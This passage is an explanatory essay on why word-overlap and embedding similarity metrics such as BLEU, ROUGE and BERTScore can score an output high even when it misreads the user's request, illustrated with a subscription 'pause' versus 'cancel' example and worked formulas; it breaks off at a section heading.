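# Why text-similarity metrics fail to show whether a model's output matches user intent

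## Text-similarity metrics and user intent

A text-similarity metric scores how close a model's output is to a reference answer. Some metrics count shared words. Others use a trained model to represent each text as a list of numbers, then compare the lists. Researchers use these metrics to grade translations, summaries and the answers of general assistants because a computer can calculate the scores quickly, without anyone reading the output. However, an output can resemble a good answer without doing what the user asked, or do what the user asked without resembling that answer.

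Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Please pause my music and news subscriptions," and the test's reference answer is "I have paused your music and news subscriptions, as you asked." The assistant outputs, "I have cancelled your music and news subscriptions, as you asked." Only one word differs from the reference, but the user has lost both subscriptions and perhaps an old price that the sellers no longer offer. Another assistant might do what the user wanted and reply, "Done. Both are on hold until you tell me otherwise," which shares almost no words with the reference.

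The request is the instruction or question that the user gives the model. A reference answer is a text, written by a person or another model, that evaluators accept as a good response and use for comparison. User intent is what the user wants done, including conditions that the request leaves unsaid. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) similarly count both explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. They introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that they trained to follow instructions. People who ask for a summary, for example, seldom add that it must not invent anything. On tasks like summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT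 21%.

Sometimes a prompt leaves nearly all of the user's intent unsaid. One sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues consists of a summary of a Broadway play followed by the words "This is the outline of the commercial for that play:". It contains no instruction, so the model has to infer that the user wants it to write the outline. In other cases the right response is a question. OpenAI says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an announcement about its rules for model behavior, that it wants models to work to understand the user's goals and to clarify assumptions and uncertain details. If our user pays for two newspapers, the best output may be "Which one?", which looks nothing like a report of a finished job.

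In a task change, an output reads well and resembles the reference answer but does something other than what the user asked. The cancellation is a task change, whereas a correct reply with a spelling mistake or a clumsy but accurate summary is not.

An evaluator might therefore want to know whether an output is close to the reference answer, whether it is well written, or whether it did what the user wanted. The cancelling assistant's output is close to the reference and well written, but it fails the user. The reply about subscriptions "on hold" is worded very differently from the reference but serves the user well. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) separates these questions in a survey of semantic communication, a branch of telecommunications that aims to deliver meaning instead of exact symbols. It lists BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and similar metrics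 under the question of whether a text preserved the original meaning or wording, and different measures, such as accuracy and task success rate, under "Did the receiver complete the intended task?"

Similarity metrics measure how close two texts are. Using the score to judge quality requires a further assumption, that higher similarity indicates better output. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes this assumption as the basis of the traditional approach. It is often reasonable. For example, a text very close to a good translation is usually a good translation too. How well the assumption holds depends on the setting and on how the metric calculates closeness.

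### Metrics that count shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the cat sat" contains two 2-grams, "the cat" and "cat sat". BLEU, the best-known word-overlap metric, starts from the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. With $y$ for the output, $r$ for the reference answer and $g$ for an n-gram, that share is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g \in y} \min\left(\text{count}_y(g),\ \text{count}_r(g)\right)}{\sum_{g \in y} \text{count}_y(g)}$$

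The minimum in the numerator caps the number of matches for each n-gram at the number of times it occurs in the reference, which is called clipping. For example, if the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is the word "the" seven times, clipping reduces the number of matches from seven to two, and $p_1$ from 1 to 2/7.

Clipping does nothing about outputs that are too short. The output "the cat" contains only words and word pairs from the reference, so its $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty, which depends on the length of the output $|y|$ and of the reference $|r|$:

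$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y| > |r| \\ e^{\,1-|r|/|y|} & \text{if } |y| \le |r| \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

For "the cat" the penalty is $e^{1-6/2}$, or about 0.14. The usual choice is $N = 4$ with equal weights $w_n = 1/4$, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of $p_1$ to $p_4$. A BLEU score near 1 means that nearly all runs of one to four words in the output also occur in the reference, and that the output is not much shorter. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a sentence that shares no four-word run with its reference scores zero. This matters less in the original use of BLEU, which pools the counts over a whole test set. For single sentences, researchers use smoothed variants.

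BLEU divides by the number of n-grams in the output, which makes it a measure of precision. ROUGE divides by the number in the reference, which makes it a measure of recall. Lin, in *ROUGE*, a 2004 paper from the University of Southern California, defined a family of such metrics for summaries. With a single reference, the basic one is

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g \in r} \min\left(\text{count}_y(g),\ \text{count}_r(g)\right)}{\sum_{g \in r} \text{count}_r(g)}$$

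A ROUGE-2 score of 0.4 means that 40% of the reference's two-word runs turn up in the output. ROUGE-L drops the fixed n and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(r,y)}{|r|}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(r,y)}{|y|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

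The parameter $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. A high ROUGE-L means much of the reference's wording appears in the output in the same order.

Lin compared ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on a small example. The reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share one two-word run with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives both 1/3, although the police are the victims in the second. Lin offered this as an argument for ROUGE-L, which ranks the candidates correctly, at 0.75 and 0.5 with $\beta = 1$. But ROUGE-L gives the same 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", which is awkward but describes the same event as the reference, as it gives to the candidate that reverses the event. ROUGE-2 happens to rank those two sentences correctly.

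### Metrics that compare embeddings

Word-overlap metrics also underrate outputs that express the right meaning in different words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first repeats the reference's opening words. Failures like this led researchers to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained model uses to represent words or texts.

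The simplest version uses one embedding for each whole text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, started from BERT, a language model that produces an embedding for every word or word fragment. Their default method averages these into a single list of numbers for the sentence. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the embeddings of the output and the reference answer, their cosine similarity is

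$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Reimers and Gurevych designed their embeddings for search and clustering. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, BERT had to process some 50 million pairs, which took about 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, the same search took about five seconds. They checked the results against people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, of how related two sentences are. Those ratings did not measure whether one sentence could replace the other for a user with a particular request.

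BERTScore keeps the embeddings of the single words. It matches each word of one text to the word with the closest embedding in the other and averages the similarities. Zhang and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, so that the product $\mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j$ of the $i$-th reference word and the $j$-th output word is their cosine similarity:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{2\,P_{\text{BERT}}\,R_{\text{BERT}}}{P_{\text{BERT}}+R_{\text{BERT}}}$$

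A high $F_{\text{BERT}}$ means that most words in each text have a close match in the other. Because the embeddings are contextual, the same word gets different numbers in different sentences, and the surrounding words have some influence on each match. An optional weighting makes rare words count more than common ones.

The raw scores are hard to interpret because in practice they fall in a narrow part of the possible range from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of a million pairs of random sentences for each language and model to get a baseline $b$, then rescaled each score $s$ to $(s-b)/(1-b)$. Unrelated pairs then score near 0, and the ranking of outputs does not change.

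Zhang and colleagues also define a metric in general terms as a function $f(x,\hat{x})$ that maps a reference sentence $x$ and a candidate sentence $\hat{x}$ to a real number. BLEU, ROUGE and the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings all fit this definition when evaluators use them to compare an output with a reference answer. The function doesn't take the user's request as an input, so the score can reflect the request only through the reference answer.

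### Learned metrics, reward models and LLM judges

Several newer measures learn from human judgments how to score outputs. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trained BERT to predict the rating a person would give an output when comparing it with the reference. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) did something similar for translation, with the source text as a third input. A reward model learns from human preferences to score outputs, often to supply the training signal for another model. InstructGPT's reward model learned to predict which of several outputs to the same prompt people would prefer. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an output or to choose between two, with or without a reference answer.

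| Measure | Input | Original use |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | output, reference answer | machine translation |
| ROUGE | output, reference answer | summarization |
| Cosine similarity with Sentence-BERT | any two sentences | search and clustering |
| BERTScore | output, reference answer | translation, image captions |
| BLEURT | output, reference answer | translation, text from structured data |
| COMET | output, reference answer, source text | translation |
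| InstructGPT's reward model | request, output | training a model to follow instructions |
| LLM judge | whatever the prompt contains | summaries, dialogue, long answers and others |

COMET is an in-between case because it uses the source text, which is part of what a user would send to a translation system. The source text makes it possible to check for content that the reference translation renders loosely. The calculation leaves out the instruction to translate because that instruction is always the same.

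### Where the metrics came from

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, a method for automatically evaluating machine translation, in 2002. Their central idea was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Two years later Lin applied the approach to summaries, largely because human grading took so long. Even simple human grading on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly American evaluation of summarization systems, would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Lin (2004) acknowledged the idea's weakness in the slides for *ROUGE*, asking whether objective evaluation is possible at all if everyone has their own good summary.

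Lin tested the metrics against human scores and found excellent agreement for some tasks. On the 100-word summaries of single documents from DUC 2002, the correlation between the systems' average ROUGE-L scores and their average human scores was 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. For 100-word summaries of several documents at once, it was between 0.49 and 0.65, depending on the year and the number of references. Lin suspected that the lower correlation was partly due to the small number of summaries in those tests, about 30 per system in some years.

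These are real successes, but ROUGE agreed with human judges who were also measuring closeness to a reference. The judges at DUC compared each summary with one written by a person and estimated how much of the content, rather than the wording, overlapped. The correlations also concern each system's average score. Each system in the 2002 single-document test had 295 summaries, and since ROUGE scores run from 0 to 1, one disastrous summary can lower a system's average by about 0.003 at most. This does no harm when the aim is to find the better of two systems, but it matters more to someone who has to rely on that one summary.

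Most important, everyone in these competitions had the same task and knew what it was. A system in a translation contest may translate badly, but it will hardly ever answer a question about the passage or write a poem on the same theme. The organisers had set the task when they designed the test, so they didn't need to measure whether a system had picked the right one. Oliva and colleagues point out that people often overlook how specific the original uses were, and they doubt that a metric's good results on one task carry over to another. They do consider word-overlap metrics especially useful where the output must match the reference closely or is short.

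A general assistant's task changes from one request to the next. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to an early version of InstructGPT. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of them, questions without a supplied text 12.4%, and brainstorming 11.2%. Summarization, the task for which Lin designed ROUGE, made up 4.2%, and translation had no separate category. These customers were trying out a model in 2022 or earlier, and the proportions have surely changed since, but requests are still varied. For a prompt such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", two excellent answers may share no ideas.

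Skill at a fixed set of tasks did not carry over well to customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other versions of GPT-3 on large public collections of language tasks, each with an instruction attached, and compared them with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a common baseline 73.4% of the time, but preferred the other two models' outputs to the baseline's only 26.8% and 29.8% of the time. The comparison was about training data and did not directly test metrics, but it suggests that working out what a user wants is a good part of the job, and a test with tasks fixed in advance leaves that part out. For their main evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the outputs instead of measuring similarity to a reference answer.

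## Why word overlap with a reference does not settle whether a request was met

The way similarity metrics calculate their scores is enough to show that an output can score high and still fail the user. Suppose the manager of a magazine writes to an assistant, "Some customers haven't paid this month. Stop their deliveries until they do, but don't lose them. Write the instruction for the billing team." The reference answer, in lower case and without punctuation so that only the words count, is "pause the subscription for all customers who have not paid this month". Two assistants produce these outputs:

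- Output A: "cancel the subscription for all customers who have not paid this month"
- Output B: "put every subscriber with an unpaid bill for the current month on hold"

If the billing team follows Output A, the magazine loses its late payers. Output B does what the manager wanted.

Output A contains 11 of the reference's 12 words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 11/12, or 0.92. BLEU-4 is based on the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the reference. Only the first word differs, so one run of each length fails to match, and the shares are 11/12, 10/11, 9/10 and 8/9. The fourth root of their product is 0.90, which is the BLEU-4 score because the texts are equally long and there is no brevity penalty. Output B shares only "for", "the" and "month" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 3/12, or 0.25 (0.24 in the common variant that combines recall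 with precision). It shares no two-word run with the reference, so its unsmoothed BLEU-4 score is 0.

Changing a word in the middle of the text lowers the score more than changing the first or last word, because it breaks up to four four-word runs instead of one. The word's meaning makes no difference. Replacing "customers" with "clients" is harmless but lowers BLEU-4 to 0.73. Replacing "not" with "now" lowers it by the same amount, although the billing team would then pause customers who have paid.

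| Output | Does what the manager wants | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cancel" for "pause" (Output A) | no | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "now" for "not" | no | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| "clients" for "customers" | yes | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Output B | yes | 0.25 | 0 |

In longer texts a single wrong word matters even less to the score. If an output differs from an n-word reference only in its first word, and the new word creates no accidental matches, then

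$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-3}{n-2}\cdot\frac{n-4}{n-3}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{n-4}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

For a 100-word message to the billing team this is 0.99. The customers lose their subscriptions just the same.

### The calculation leaves out the request

An evaluator wants to know whether an output gives the user what they want. A similarity metric only compares the output with a reference answer, and it always gives the same score for the same two texts. If an output is acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another, but the reference is the same in both, the score will also be the same, so no cut-off can be right both times.

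Suppose a second manager sends the same request, but told the assistant last week to leave schools alone because they pay once a term. An output identical to the reference scores 1 for both managers, even though it stops the second manager's deliveries to every school and so serves only the first.

Changing the instruction while keeping the reference has the same effect, and *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small language models, turns this into a measurement. Each model answers the same questions under a standard instruction and under a changed one that calls for a different response. A match with the standard correct answer $a$ is a success under the standard instruction and a failure under the changed one. The instruction-following failure rate is

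$$\text{IFFR} = P\left(\hat{y}^{\,\text{changed}} = a \;\middle|\; \hat{y}^{\,\text{standard}} = a\right)$$

If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right under the standard instruction and gives the same answer to 30 of those 50 after the instruction changes, its rate is 60%. The rate excludes questions the model got wrong under the standard instruction. Otherwise, a weak model could seem to follow the changed instruction merely because it seldom finds the standard answer.

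BLEU leaves out even simple facts about the input. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, noted that neither the brevity penalty nor the n-gram counts directly use the length of the source sentence, only the lengths of the reference translations. This is sensible in translation because a professional who has read the source writes the reference, so its length already reflects the source's.

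A similarity score contains some information about the request, because whoever wrote the reference answer usually knew what was asked. How much it contains depends on how well that one answer represents all the acceptable ones.

### One reference out of billions of acceptable answers

Papineni and colleagues remarked at the outset that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to count them for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words each. Annotators entered English alternatives for each phrase, such as "PM", "head of government" and "premier" for "prime minister", and a program combined these into whole sentences. One annotator's work on an Arabic sentence yielded a median of 1.5 million translations. After the program merged all the annotators' work, the median was about 210 billion for the Arabic sentences and 850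 billion for the Chinese ones.

Many different texts can meet the same request, so an output's similarity to one of them is poor evidence of whether it meets the request. Output B is a good instruction to the billing team, but its wording is very different from the reference the evaluators happened to write. Output A differs from that reference by only one word, yet it is not an acceptable instruction.

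Dreyer and Marcu concluded that metrics such as BLEU fail because they have too few references. They instead counted the edits between an output and the closest translation in the whole set of references, then divided by that translation's length, so a perfect translation would score zero. Their metric ranked five translation systems in the same order as human judges did, while BLEU and two other metrics did not.

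But even these enormous sets were incomplete. Independent translations by other professionals had an average edit distance of 19% from the nearest member for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits involved small differences, such as an optional "the", an equivalent missing from the set (such as "this" for "that"), or a variant spelling. Output A needs only one edit in 12 words, or 8%, so a cut-off loose enough to accept the average independent translation from Arabic would also accept Output A's cancellation. Building the sets took between 4 and 7.5 hours per sentence, even though acceptable translations all have the same meaning. For a request such as "suggest a birthday present for my father", nobody could list all the acceptable answers.

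### A sum of matches and a list of conditions

The manager's request contains several conditions. The instruction must stop deliveries, keep the accounts open, apply to customers who haven't paid, apply to all of them, and concern this month. Let $c_j(y)$ be 1 if the output meets condition $j$ and 0 if it does not. If every condition is essential, success is a product, whereas ROUGE-1 is an average over the words of the reference:

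$$\text{success}(y) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j(y), \qquad \text{ROUGE-1}(y) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i=1}^{|r|} \text{match}_i(y)$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero, whereas one missing word lowers the average by $1/|r|$. BLEU also multiplies, but its factors are the shares for runs of different lengths, and each share is an average over the text. This is why Output B, which meets every condition, has a BLEU-4 score of zero and Output A does not.

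Benchmarks that check instructions one at a time often multiply the pass/fail results, so an output that fails one instruction scores zero. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what language models forget during further training, scores two sets of instruction-following tests by the share of examples in which the output satisfies all constraints. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, reports both the share of individual instructions followed and the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction. These two figures can differ widely. If a model follows each of five instructions with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it follows all five only 59% of the time.

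If a score adds one point for each condition an output meets, a cut-off at the maximum accepts only outputs that meet every condition. But ROUGE-1 adds up matching words, so a cut-off at the maximum rejects every output that leaves out a word of the reference, including Output B. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 to accept Output B also accepts every other output in the table above.

However, not every request is a list of strict requirements. A summary that omits one of ten points is still useful, and a reader may well think it about nine-tenths as good as a complete one. An average is a reasonable model of what people want from such tasks. This is consistent with ROUGE's close agreement with human judges on summaries of single documents.

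### Goodman on similarity

The objection that closeness to a reference depends on what one compares is older than the metrics. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1970) argued that calling two things similar means little until someone has decided which respects to compare and how much each one counts.

Similarity can't be defined as sharing at least one property, because any two things share some property, so everything would be similar to everything. If similar things had to share all their properties, nothing would be similar to anything else. Goodman showed that counting shared properties also fails, at least if each class of things counts as a property. In a world of $n$ things, any two of them belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes, because each of the other $n-2$ things can be in the class or out of it, so every pair shares the same number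 of properties. Output A shares with the reference the property of having twelve words, and Output B shares the property of keeping the customers. Neither output is closer to the reference until someone decides which properties matter.

Goodman argued that counting only important properties, or weighting properties by importance, does not solve the problem, because importance is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest. At an airport, a spectator may sort luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. In another example, two glasses of colourless liquid look alike and a third is bright red. The first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of food dye, so for someone who is thirsty, the first and third are the similar pair.

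Goodman made the same point about actions. A person who says "Do that again" to someone who has just swatted a fly may want either another dead fly or the same arm movement. Whether two actions count as the same behaviour depends on our purposes. Pausing and cancelling a subscription are the same to a printer who needs to know how many copies to print this month, but very different to a manager who wants the customers back.

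Having the metric compare meanings instead of words does not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman held that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning, and that sameness of meaning is a matter of degree. Two terms are closer in meaning if the only phrases that apply to one and not the other are uninteresting. For the manager, "pause" and "put on hold" probably differ only in uninteresting ways, but "pause" and "cancel" differ in an interesting way, because the phrase "can restart without signing up again" applies to a paused subscription and not to a cancelled one.

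Goodman's conclusion that similarity is of almost no use in philosophy was probably too strong. Psychologists have since built formal models of similarity in which the features and their weights change with the context, and these models fit many of people's judgments. But they need the context as an input, which $m(y, r)$ does not take. Goodman also granted that similarity is clear enough where ordinary circumstances narrow it down. Translation, for which Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU, is such a case because the task is always the same.

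### Similarity under a stated condition

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, found the same ambiguity in semantic textual similarity, a standard test in which people and models rate how alike two sentences are. They described a person's overall rating as a weighted sum. With $c_i$ for an aspect of the two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, such as colour or size, the rating is

$$\sum_{i} w_i \,\text{sim}_{c_i}(s_1, s_2), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

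The weights $w_i$ are hidden. Each rater chooses their own, usually without noticing, and the rating instructions do not mention them.

To apply the formula to the two outputs, we can divide the instruction to the billing team into the action, the customers and the month. Output B matches the reference on all three, so its similarity is 1 whatever the weights are. Output A matches on the customers and the month but not the action, so its similarity is 1 minus the weight of the action. ROUGE-1 in effect gives the action a weight of 1/12, because one of the twelve words expresses it. A manager who would rather have no instruction than one that cancels subscriptions would give it a weight close to 1. The weights should depend on the user's intent, but ROUGE-1 does not take that intent as input.

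Even with correct weights, a weighted sum can give a high score to an output that fails the user. If the action has a weight of 0.9, an output that pauses the wrong customers may lose less than 0.1. The evaluator also needs to know which failures the user would not accept, however well the output scores otherwise.

To remove the ambiguity, Deshpande and colleagues specified the aspect on which two sentences were compared. They took pairs of captions for similar photographs and asked people to write one condition under which the captions were alike and another under which they were not. Other people then rated each pair under each condition from 1 to 5. In one pair, the first caption describes a tennis player jumping and swinging a racket in front of an audience, and the second describes a young woman playing tennis while a ball girl fetches a ball behind her. The pair scored 5 for "the sport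 being played" and 1 for "the number of people". The dataset has 18,908 ratings.

Models from that time did badly on the new test. SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, had reached a rank correlation of 88 (out of 100) with human ratings on an ordinary similarity test. On the new test it reached 47.5, and GPT-4 reached 43.6.

Errors in the ratings may explain part of these low figures. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-rated the 2,834 validation examples, and the new labels differed from the original ones on 55% of them. They attributed this to mistakes in the original labels, badly defined conditions and unclear instructions. One condition was "the table", which could refer to its type, shape or size. Another was the colour of an animal, although one of the sentences did not mention any colour.

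The 55% partly reflects rules that Tu and colleagues added, such as allowing only a 1, 3 or 5 for a yes-or-no condition, so it does not mean that more than half of the original labels were plainly wrong. However, they had also run a pilot on 150 examples with the original guidelines, and the new labels matched the old ones exactly only 40% of the time. People evidently disagree a good deal about similarity even when told which aspect to judge.

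*Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025), a later study, found a lower error rate. The researchers used language models to reword the conditions and re-rate the training examples, and averaged the new ratings with the old. They then checked 300 examples by hand and judged 23% of the original ratings inaccurate, about a third of those seriously so. On the same test sentences, a model trained on the cleaned data reached a correlation of 73.9, compared with 69.7 for one trained on the original data.

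Stating the aspect more clearly helps, but the rater may still have to guess the purpose. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala give the example of comparing the numbers 2 and 3. One rater may consider them similar because they are close, while another may consider them dissimilar because they are not equal. The first rater is right if the purpose is to roughly estimate a crowd, and the second is right if it is to book a hotel.

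Albayrakoglu (2026), in *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, brings in context differently, by removing the words that two documents share with a third before comparing the two. The aim is to measure how much each of several sources contributed to a text, apart from what the sources have in common. The method still uses shared words as a proxy for shared meaning. Albayrakoglu calls this an approximation, since shared words are neither necessary nor sufficient for shared meaning.

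### Adding more references

When one reference is too few, the natural response is to add more, which both BLEU and ROUGE allow. ROUGE compares the output with each reference and takes the highest score. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of the references. Papineni and colleagues warned that adding references generally raises scores. A human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

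The same rule limits how much extra references can help. Adding candidates cannot lower a maximum, so Output A keeps its ROUGE-1 score of at least 0.92 as long as the original reference stays in the set. (Lin's released software averages over sets that each leave out one reference, so the score can fall somewhat there.) Its BLEU score cannot fall either. If we add the reference "put all subscribers with an unpaid bill for this month on hold", Output B's ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.25 to 0.75, which is still below the score of Output A, the cancellation.

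Adding references can raise the score of a wrong output. Suppose another writer contributes a correct instruction, "put customers with unpaid bills on hold but do not cancel the subscription for anyone". Because it contains "cancel the subscription for", every run of one to four words in Output A now occurs in one reference or the other. Output A therefore gets a BLEU-4 score of 1, even though the new reference explicitly forbids what it says to do.

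Experiments show that additional references improve metrics in some settings. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) found that the correlation between metrics and human ratings of dialogue rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. In one example, a customer asks for the bill and the model replies "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". People gave this reply the top rating of 5. Its BLEU-2 score, which is based on matching single words and word pairs, was 0.03 against the single reference "ok, how was everything?" and 0.33 against a larger set that included "i'll be right back with it". The larger set raised the score of a good reply, but it would also give a high score to "i'll be right back with coffee", which differs from one of the references only in its last word and does not meet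 the customer's request.

For translation the evidence is mixed:

- *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) compared 22 systems and found that BLEU with several references agreed with human judgments no better than BLEU with one. Changing the kind of reference helped more, and references that people had paraphrased from the standard translations worked best.
- Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, found that extra paraphrases generally improved BLEU, but only slightly, even when people had written them to be as different from each other as possible.
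- *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) reported significant improvements for traditional metrics on several tasks, including translation, summaries and image captions, after adding varied references with the same meaning.
- *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) had a language model write the references and increased their number from 2 to 30, which raised the correlation of a BLEU variant with human judgments by 8 percentage points.

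More references seem worth having, particularly now that models can write them cheaply, because they can keep good outputs with unusual wording from scoring too low. That change alone can raise a metric's correlation with human judgments, even if a bad output that differs from a good answer by one word still scores too high.

### Giving rare words more weight

Another reply is that a match on "pause" should count for more than a match on "the". *Machine Translation using Semantic Web Technologies* (2017), a survey, describes how the NIST metric modifies BLEU by giving more weight to matches on rare words. BERTScore has a similar option. The idea is sound for many texts, because rare words such as names and technical terms often carry most of the content.

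Giving rarer words more weight changes little in the subscription example. Even if the metric ignores common words altogether and weights "pause", "subscription", "customers", "paid" and "month" equally, Output A matches every word except "pause" and scores 0.8, while Output B matches only "month" and scores 0.2. Output A would fall below one half only if "pause" had more weight than the other four words combined, and there's no reason to think it is that much rarer than "subscription".

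Weighting words by rarity does harm when the decisive word is common. The output "pause the subscription for all customers who have paid this month" leaves out "not" before "paid", so it targets the customers who paid instead of those who didn't. With equal weights, its ROUGE-1 score is 0.92. With weight only on the five rarer words, the score rises to 1, because "not" is very common in English and no longer counts. The same happens with "all", "only", "before" and "or", on which a request can easily depend. A word's rarity in a large collection of texts doesn't show how much it matters to what this user wants.

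### How often outputs fail this way

The argument proves that an output can score high and fail, but not how often real outputs do. In many cases the errors are visible in the wording. Papineni and colleagues give two translations of a Chinese sentence about an army obeying its party. The good one begins "It is a guide to action which ensures", and 17 of its 18 words occur in the references. The bad one reads "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct". Only 8 of its 14 words match, and only one of its 13 two-word sequences. If most failures looked like this, low overlap would be a good sign of failure. In their test on 500 sentences, BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did.

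The BLEU paper acknowledges that the metric only needs to agree with human judgments on average over a whole test set. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if all the references have "economy of East Asia", but other systems lose points in similar ways, and these losses balance out in a comparison. This argument is plausible for differences in phrasing. But if one system wrongly cancelled subscriptions more often than another, the comparison would barely reflect it, because such mistakes hardly lower the score.

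In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and they gave two significant counterexamples to its agreement with human judgments. These show that BLEU does not always agree with human judgments, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such metrics are wrong. That rate will depend on the model, the kind of request and how many words determine the result. Measuring it requires outputs that someone has checked to see what they actually do.

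## What distance between embeddings measures

Output B, which puts the late payers on hold as the manager wanted, scored only 0.25 on ROUGE-1. Comparing embeddings largely corrects this low score. If a model represents "subscriber" and "customers" by similar lists of numbers, a metric can give Output B credit for using one word where the reference uses the other. But the model will probably also represent "cancel" and "pause" by similar numbers, so Output A gains credit too.

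### Why opposites lie close together

Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words occur. BERT, for example, learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, and words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar embeddings. This helps with paraphrases because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. But words with opposite meanings also tend to occur in similar contexts. Both "enable" and "disable" fit the gap in "___ the firewall before you install the update", and "pause", "cancel" and "renew" all fit the gap in "please ___ my subscription".

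*Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) measured how similar the contexts of paired words are. The researchers took 1,358 pairs of strongly contrasting words and also paired one word from each with a synonym and with a random word about as common as the first word's opposite. For example, they paired "agitation" with "calmness", with "ferment" and with an unrelated word. Similarity averaged 0.064 for opposites, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs, so opposites appeared in slightly more similar contexts than synonyms did. The scores also varied widely within each group, and the researchers concluded that shared contexts alone can't show whether two words agree or contrast.

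The same researchers asked people about 288 pairs of contrasting verbs. For 91% of the pairs, the most common answer was that each action undoes the other, as with "enter" and "exit". Two instructions with nearly identical embeddings may therefore have opposite effects.

The pattern shows up in trained embeddings. According to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019), the words closest to "small" in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, include "tiny" and "little" but also "large" and "big". *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper about building a large collection of Turkish synonyms, describes the same problem with words in the same category, such as "cat" and "dog". "Pause" and "cancel" are probably another such pair, since both are things one does to a subscription. The paper also cites findings that the problem persists in newer embeddings after contrastive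 training, in which a model learns to move matching texts together and other texts apart.

Opposites don't appear in identical contexts, though. *Computing Lexical Contrast* describes a 1989 experiment in which people saw sentences with an adjective removed, and most did not mistake the missing word for its opposite. A model that uses the whole sentence can therefore learn to distinguish opposites to some extent.

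### One vector for a whole text

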